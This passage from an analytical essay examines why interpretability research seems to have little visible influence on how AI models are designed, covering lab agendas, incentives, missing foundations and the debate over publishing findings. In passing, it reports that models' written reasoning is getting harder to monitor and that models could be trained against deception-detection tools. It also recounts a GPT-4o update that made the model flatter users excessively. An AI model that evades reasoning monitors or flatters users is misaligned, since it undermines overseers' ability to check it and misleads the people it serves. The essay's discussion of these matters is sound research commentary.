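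Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

This makes the two changes of agenda less alike than they appear. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team was pleasantly surprised by how much it could learn from reading a model's reasoning, though it warned that changes in training could easily spoil this. A year later, Anthropic gave the decline of written reasoning as one of its main arguments for looking inside models. In both cases, a property of the newest models influenced which methods seemed worth pursuing.

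Anthropic still works on its older tools and on basic research. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new kind of SAE, "turn-averaged", which seems, from its name, to summarise a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token. Lindsey also lists basic science among the team's current directions, particularly how models think and how they generalise from training.

### The defence of curiosity

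At a workshop in December 2025, the organisers asked Bau for an opinion on the Google DeepMind post. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, distinguishes three purposes for interpretability. The first is to detect when a model's output differs from what it represents internally. The second, which Bau considers the most important, is to help people understand more as AI improves, for example by learning what a model has discovered. The third is scientific, since humans used to be the only clear example of rational thought and AI is a second one that researchers can take apart.

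Bau defends the third purpose with the story of Galileo. In 1609, Venetian glassmakers had a thriving trade in spectacles, and Galileo used their glass to increase the magnification of the newly invented spyglass from threefold to twentyfold. The Venetian Senate saw its military value and doubled his salary. He then pointed the spyglass at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

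A reader objected that Galileo wasn't acting out of idle curiosity, because he hoped to shed light on the great scientific disputes of his time. Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised position is closer to that of Google DeepMind's team, which also wants exploratory research to begin where important findings seem likely.

The story has two other weaknesses as an argument. One success can't show how often curiosity-driven research succeeds, because people rarely retell the searches that found nothing. The story also shows that such research can owe a lot to practical work. The spectacle trade made good lenses available, much as AI companies now provide the models that interpretability researchers study.

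In the online discussion of the Google DeepMind post, one critic argued that planning for impact steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from small steps. One pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also helped to create the dangers of AI.

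Nanda and colleagues accept part of the objection. They agree that undirected research may well produce the most important insights and that some of the field should pursue it, though they disagree among themselves about how much. Their claim is about which project the next researcher should choose. They think too many interpretability researchers already follow their curiosity, because that is what attracted them to the field, but they are unsure whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. They recommend exploring freely for a fixed period, often two weeks, and then looking for a task that tests whether the insight is real.

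Two weeks is short for work like Cammarata's, which took many months. The team allows longer periods for some subjects and says researchers can continue if they see progress, but following its advice strictly might have ended Cammarata's project early. According to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview, Nanda thinks the most ambitious form of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead. If Cammarata is right about neurons, that judgement was premature. So far, though, the essay offers a more readable picture of networks, and showing what people can do with that picture would take tests on practical problems.

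### More influence or less independence?

Anthropic's change is fairly good evidence that interpretability has gained influence, because the company wants answers that it can't easily get by reading a model's output. But the demand comes mainly from people who monitor and investigate models, so we can infer little from it about whether the people who design and train models want the research too.

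Google DeepMind's change is much weaker evidence of influence, since it began partly because the team was disappointed in its own results. The team's wider scope also complicates comparisons over time. A team that adds prompting experiments and methods for controlling models will probably have more practical successes, but some of them won't be successes for interpretability as this reference defines it.

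*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply from 2026, argues that researchers who have to beat simpler methods on a task will keep methods that score well and neglect those that help them understand the model. As an example, it says the method for describing activations in words fails on both counts, because the descriptions can be invented and nobody can trace which part of an activation produced them. The concern about understanding is fair, but the method proved useful in the audits by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

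A practical test can also be a test of understanding. For example, Nanda and colleagues include among their proxy tasks using an explanation to predict how a small change to a prompt will alter a model's behaviour. A researcher can pass that test only by getting something right about the model. The larger risk is to questions that nobody yet knows how to test, including most of Bau's questions about the nature of thought.

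The team also responds to the suspicion that it changed course to prove its worth to Google, saying that it has a lot of freedom and that people outside the large AI companies had argued for much the same approach. Outsiders can't check how free the team is, but the second point is persuasive. But a company can influence research without giving orders. Researchers with access to Gemini will naturally work on problems they notice in Gemini, and they are also best placed to say which problems are urgent.

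Companies also help to set the agenda for academics. Goodfire and Anthropic organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers about the field's next five years, for which Potts, who teaches at Stanford, wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). Potts describes an "awkward time" in which success stories were multiplying while other people's responses still ranged from scepticism to dismissal.

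Interpretability researchers have always studied models that others built, but they now have less say in whether their research counts as a success. A team that wanted to understand a network could judge its own explanations, while a team that promises help within 18 months needs a safety team to find its work useful. This outside check makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves, but it puts long projects at a disadvantage. According to Wiblin, the field has grown from a handful of people to hundreds in five years, so it should have room for both kinds of work. Sam Altman's interest in Cammarata's research, which The Information reported, suggests that companies may pay for both.

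## Explanations of why influence is hard to see

People who monitor models pay attention to interpretability research, but there is still little evidence that it influences the people who design them. Researchers have offered six explanations. In three of them, the research has little influence because engineers don't need to understand models, the field rewards the wrong work, or it lacks clear aims. In two others, it has more influence than outsiders can see, because ideas spread without citations or because companies keep their methods private. The last is that most of the influence is still to come. More than one of these could be true.

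### Engineers may not need to understand models

The simplest explanation is that scale and trial and error improve models without anyone understanding them. People usually support this with *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which draws on 70 years of AI research and describes the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helped for a while, and then a general method that used far more computing power overtook it. In 1997, for example, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, which disappointed researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game.

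Sutton doesn't mention interpretability. He warns against building in "how we think we think", but networks learn induction heads by themselves. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a hard reading of the lesson, that scale is all anyone needs, from a soft one, that methods based on human knowledge have historically lost to methods based on computation. Only the hard reading rules out useful findings about how networks work. On the soft reading, an engineer could still use such a finding to design a layer that uses computing power better.

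Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte. They argue that if such a short explanation captured what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. In their view, a short explanation will therefore leave out the unusual cases, where many of the risks arise.

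Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability research "roughly nonexistent" and want to scale it down. They support this with a list of disappointments. In one, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that performed a single task, and the explanation worked less well when they slightly changed the task's format.

A 2023 dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, puts numbers on the problem of partial explanations. One way to score an explanation is to replace part of a model with what the explanation predicts, then measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text:

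share explained = (baseline loss − loss with the explanation) ÷ (baseline loss − full model's loss)

Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better, and the baseline is a crude predictor, such as one that uses only word frequencies. If the baseline's loss is 7 and the full model's is 2, an explanation with a loss of 2.1 scores 98%. One participant roughly estimated that losing the last 2% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5, so an explanation could score 90% and cover only what much weaker models can also do. One of the best explanations at the time covered a single attention head in GPT-2 Small. It scored 77% for that head, and a more specific version scored 30–40%.

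These are good arguments against the possibility of completely explaining a large model, but much weaker arguments against the claim that interpretability has influence. The findings that led to design changes were short descriptions of one component or one fault. For example, researchers noticed that attention heads use the first token as a sink without needing to explain 98% of a transformer. Hendrycks and Hiscott also favour representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks helped to develop it, and it overlaps with steering, so by this report's definitions they reject one branch of interpretability and recommend another.

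Potts argues that designs informed by interpretability need not be the hand-crafted kind that the bitter lesson warns about. Early transformers gave each position in a text its own fixed code. Researchers studied the limits of this scheme and what models had learned, then developed codes that work on much longer texts. Potts says that simply scaling up the old scheme would not have been enough. This analysis helped models to scale, though Potts counts it as interpretability only "in a broad sense".

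If scale and trial and error explain the lack of influence, design changes inspired by interpretability should fade as models grow. The largest Nemotron 3 model uses Mamba-2 layers, which is evidence against the strong version of this explanation. But most of the improvement in models since 2012 has no known link to interpretability, so the weaker claim that engineers can usually manage without it fits the record well.

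### The field rewards new methods more than useful ones

Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers have little reason to test whether their methods help anyone, because they can publish a new method without showing any use for it, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". In the cycle they describe, developers see little evidence that the methods work and don't adopt them, so researchers get little feedback from practical use.

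Orgad and colleagues admit that mainstream machine learning has some of the same faults. Its shared benchmarks offset them, having moved from recognising handwritten digits to much harder tests, but interpretability has no equivalent benchmarks.

Orgad and colleagues also describe practical barriers that better incentives wouldn't remove. Using interpretability methods takes specialised software and detailed knowledge of model internals, which most engineers lack. Findings from small models and single tokens may also not carry over to real products. Orgad and colleagues write that to convince people whose priority is better models, the field needs decisive evidence that its methods beat the alternatives with little extra effort, and that many lines of research lack such evidence.

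Their one statistic on reviewing is that 21.8% of workshop submissions were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer, which is weak support. If each paper had three reviewers who judged independently, a typical reviewer would have flagged only about 8% of papers. The workshop's subject was actionable interpretability, so the rate might be much higher at an ordinary conference, but nobody has published a figure for comparison.

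In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI, describes a different fault in the field's incentives. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of whether an explanation is complete and correct. A researcher who adopts a somewhat stricter measure may therefore do better work but report a less impressive result. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour, while Orgad and colleagues want more credit for usefulness. These aims needn't conflict, but a reviewer could prefer different papers depending on which one they prioritised.

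If incentives are the main problem, methods should improve once researchers have to beat ordinary baselines. The evidence so far is mixed. AxBench compared steering methods with such baselines, and prompting won easily. This suggests that weak standards had been hiding poor methods rather than overlooked useful ones. But Jørgensen and Hansen then used better labels to bring sparse autoencoders (SAEs) much closer to competing methods, which is the kind of improvement a benchmark is supposed to encourage.

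Benchmarks can also distort research. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a generally favourable review of Google DeepMind's new agenda, warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the more it may drift from the goal it stands for. Mainstream machine learning has progressed rapidly despite the same problem, so this is more a reason to replace benchmarks regularly than to do without them.

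### Nobody has agreed what an explanation should do

Moshkovitz and colleagues see poor incentives as only part of a deeper problem. In their view, explainability researchers developed methods before settling what an explanation is for or how to recognise a good one. As a result, one team's findings don't add to another's.

LIME explains a prediction by making small changes to the input, recording the model's outputs, and fitting a simpler model to them. The user has to choose how large the changes can be, but no one has defined what that choice means for the explanation. Two people can choose different settings, get different explanations of the same prediction, and have no principled way to decide between them. SAEs have a similar problem because researchers choose how many features can be active at once without a formal account of what a feature should be.

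Tests of whether explanations are faithful to a model have the same problem. One test checks whether an explanation changes when researchers randomise the model's weights. Another changes the parts of the input that the explanation identifies as important, and a third retrains the model without them. These tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another, and researchers can reasonably disagree about whether it is faithful.

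Moshkovitz and colleagues found signs of this confusion among the 34 people they surveyed, who had used 40 different methods between them. Almost a quarter (23.5%) hadn't known which method to choose, and 26.5% had been unsure how to set its parameters.

They consider three opposing views:

- **It is too early for foundations.** Many current methods are broken, so researchers should discard them and explore, not build theories around them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations include clear goals and tests, which would apply to future methods too.
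- **New methods bring quicker benefits.** A rough tool can help someone now, while a theory may take years. They accept this but think that neglecting principles wastes more effort in the long run.
- **Foundations can come later.** Deep learning worked before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that deep learning researchers could see predictions improving on shared benchmarks, whereas explainability researchers have no such signal.

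The comparison with deep learning is the most serious challenge to their position. They reply convincingly but concede a lot, because their reply implies that the field could manage without agreed definitions if it had a good measure of progress. That brings their explanation close to that of Orgad and colleagues.

Ease of use seems to matter more for adoption than clear definitions do. Moshkovitz and colleagues give counterfactual explanations as an example of a method with a precise aim, which is to find the smallest change to an input that would change the model's answer, such as the extra income an applicant would need to get a loan. Yet the developers whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed had all used LIME, SHAP or both, even though Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise those methods for their unclear settings.

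Moshkovitz and colleagues also limit their criticism to methods meant to help particular users. They exempt research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding, which includes much of the work that influenced model designs. Olsson and colleagues didn't need a general definition of explanation to describe induction heads, and the designers of H3 didn't need one to use the description. Missing foundations therefore better account for why explanations don't help a doctor or a loan officer than for why findings don't reach model designers.

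### Ideas can spread without citations

Some influence may be hard to see because it changes how engineers think, which citation counts don't measure. This fits Orgad and colleagues' view that interpretability's impact is mainly conceptual. Potts argues that all major innovations in AI come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, even when the analysis is informal and nobody calls it interpretability.

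Potts's argument works only if research counts as interpretability because of its method. This reference classifies research by its main aim, so much of that analysis belongs to mainstream machine learning. That leaves the narrower claim that engineers absorb ideas from interpretability researchers and use them without credit.

Some influence surely goes uncredited, but H3 and gpt-oss credit their sources, and Hyena goes further. Its acknowledgements, quoted in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, say that the work "would not have been possible without" research on the mechanisms of transformers, among other help. Acknowledgements are often generous, so this doesn't prove that Hyena needed the research. But researchers who give this much credit are unlikely to be concealing a much larger influence.

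Shared vocabulary is also poor evidence of which field influenced the other. Engineers introduced residual connections to make deep networks easier to train, years before interpretability researchers popularised the term "residual stream". An engineer who uses the term may have learned a new way to think about transformers or just a new name for a familiar part.

A better test would look at design decisions. If ideas from interpretability matter, engineers who know them should propose different designs from equally skilled engineers who don't. A company or university could compare the designs proposed by engineers who take a course on interpretability with those of engineers who don't, both before and after the course, but nobody seems to have done so.

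### Companies and researchers may withhold results

Leading companies publish little about how they design their models, so they could be using interpretability without outsiders knowing. Potts's account of a fault in GPT-4o shows how this makes influence hard to see. In April 2025, an update made the model flatter users to an extreme degree. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. "As far as the public knows", no analysis of circuits or activations played a part.

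In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), chief executive Eric Ho uses the same incident to argue for interpretability. OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off before the release, and Ho thinks better tools might have let them trace that impression to a specific change in the model. Both accounts imply that OpenAI's published explanation did not draw on interpretability tools, though its staff may have tried some privately.

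Researchers have also considered hiding results on purpose. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether interpretability might make AI more capable faster than it makes AI safe. They described three ways it could increase capabilities: a finding might directly suggest a better model, a finding might motivate someone else's design, as with H3 and Hyena, or interpretability tools might help engineers test changes more quickly.

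Hobbhahn and Chan thought that interpretability had so far produced very few capability gains. They suspected this was because it lagged too far behind the newest models to be useful, though that could change. But they also saw strong reasons to publish, since open work lets more people contribute, exposes errors, and gives newcomers a way into the field. As a compromise, they proposed matching the audience to the risk, so that researchers would first share the most sensitive findings with a few trusted people and publish harmless ones widely.

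The people they consulted disagreed:

- **Neel Nanda** thought that the choice of research mattered more than whether to publish it, and that secrecy would hold back a field with much still to learn. Nanda also hoped the field would prize understanding over making models better.
- **Stephen Casper** pointed out that techniques for making models more interpretable often make them less capable. Casper added that if work is too risky to publish, it may be better not to do it.
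- **Nate Soares** wanted, ideally, a large community that shared results internally, kept them from everyone else, and promised not to use them to make AI more capable.

In a separate post, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares accepted that the field was probably not yet close to findings that would significantly increase capabilities, and that secrecy would slow the field's growth. But Soares expected interpretability research to produce serious capability gains before it became good enough to make a real difference to safety, and expected that researchers would need to start keeping their findings private before then.

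One reader replied that this treats interpretability as a search for a single great insight, when much of it is building tools. Software improves because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it, which can't happen in secret. The reader would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their own models. In the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post, another participant admired Anthropic's research on transformer circuits but thought publishing it had probably done harm, because it had inspired work like Hyena.

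The supporters of publication have mostly won. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still publish interpretability research, and a reader of Gao's post welcomed the variety this brings. Orgad and colleagues mention the fear of dual use but count better performance among the field's legitimate goals. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* openly describes the company's use of interpretability in training as a way to guide models to share human values.

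The dispute is also now less about who may read a finding and more about what developers may do with it. In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan listed as a lesser concern that companies might train models against published tools for detecting deception, which would make those tools less reliable. That concern is now close to the centre of the argument, for example in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum discussion of Goodfire's approach.

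Withholding results therefore probably hides little of the influence on earlier models, though a group that kept its results secret would leave no public trace. Company secrecy is a more plausible explanation, but it also has limits. Alibaba, Nvidia and Moonshot AI publish many details of their architectures, which show some influence from interpretability but not a great deal. Secrecy could hide a much larger influence only if closed developers used interpretability very differently. They might, since Anthropic in particular employs many more interpretability researchers than most developers of open models. But Anthropic also has good reasons to advertise its successes.

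### The benefits of basic science can take time

Gao defends trying to fully understand networks as a big bet with a big payoff, and accepts that it may be impossible. In 2025, Ho guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide were working full-time on interpretability and compared the field to early microscopy, which mattered mostly for the biology it later made possible. Bau makes a similar case for curiosity. Orgad and colleagues, who want more practical work, also think it is too early to give up, since models have existed in their current form for only about five years.

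Part of the disagreement between critics and defenders is about when the field began. Hendrycks and Hiscott write of more than a decade of effort because they include early work on image networks. The field looks much younger to someone who starts with large language models.

Potts lists number theory among the subjects that people once thought irrelevant. Its history is a good test of this explanation, because the application and the theorem behind it both have clear dates. In 1763, Leonhard Euler published a theorem about the remainders left by powers of whole numbers. In 1940, the mathematician G. H. Hardy could still write that nobody had found a military use for number theory. Then, in 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman used Euler's theorem in RSA, a method of encryption that became a standard way to protect messages. With very small numbers, it works like this:

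1. The receiver picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33.
2. The receiver subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results: 2 × 10 = 20.
3. The receiver finds two numbers whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, such as 3 and 7. The receiver publishes 33 and 3 but keeps 7 secret.
4. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides it by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
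5. The receiver calculates 31⁷ and divides it by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.

The last step recovers the message because of Euler's result. In practice the primes are enormous, and the method relies on how hard it is to find them from their product.

The delay was 214 years, so a long wait doesn't show that research is useless. The case also supports the secrecy explanation. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had worked out essentially the same method in 1973, but the public didn't learn of it until 1997.

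However, number theory is a weak justification for a long delay before interpretability becomes useful. Few people needed to encrypt messages to strangers before computer networks existed, whereas interpretability's intended users already exist and often work in the same building as the researchers. A finding about GPT-2 may also not apply to the models of 2030, while Euler's theorem will still be true. Once someone had used the theorem, its contribution was obvious, because the proof that RSA works depends on it. Potts's list also leaves out subjects that stayed obscure, so it can't show how often obscure work eventually becomes useful.

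Delays within interpretability have been much shorter. H3 appeared in the same year as the study of induction heads, and the first gate meant to replace attention sinks came four years after researchers noticed the behaviour in BERT. If a few years is typical, important findings from 2024 to 2026 should start to influence model designs by about 2030. Defenders of the field could reasonably ask for that much time, but probably not for decades.

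### Observations that would separate the explanations

For now, several of these explanations fit the same facts. A reader who finds no trace of interpretability research in a new model's technical report can't tell whether the engineers ignored it, absorbed it without noticing, kept quiet about it, or will use it in a few years. But the explanations imply different results if someone looks elsewhere or changes the conditions.

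| Possible observation | Would support | Would count against |
|---|---|---|
| A closed company opens its design records, and they rarely mention interpretability | Scale and trial and error | Secrecy |
| Conferences require ordinary baselines, and interpretability methods start to win | Poor incentives | Scale and trial and error |
| Methods win on those benchmarks but don't help on new tasks | Missing foundations | Poor incentives |
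| Engineers who learn interpretability concepts produce better designs than a similar group | Uncited ideas | Scale and trial and error |
| Findings from 2024–2026 have a traceable effect on leading models by 2030 | Normal delay | Scale and trial and error |

Company records, particularly dated notes on why a team tried one design and rejected another, would be the most informative evidence. Researchers could use them to tell whether secrecy is hiding influence or there is little to find, and might also discover ideas that engineers used but didn't cite. A company could let a historian or auditor read the notes for an old model without giving away much to competitors.

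Requiring comparisons with ordinary baselines would be easier, because conference organisers could do it without any company's permission. A single year of results wouldn't show much, since methods developed under the old incentives might do worse than the baselines at first. If methods were still doing worse after several years, incentives would no longer be a good explanation for it.
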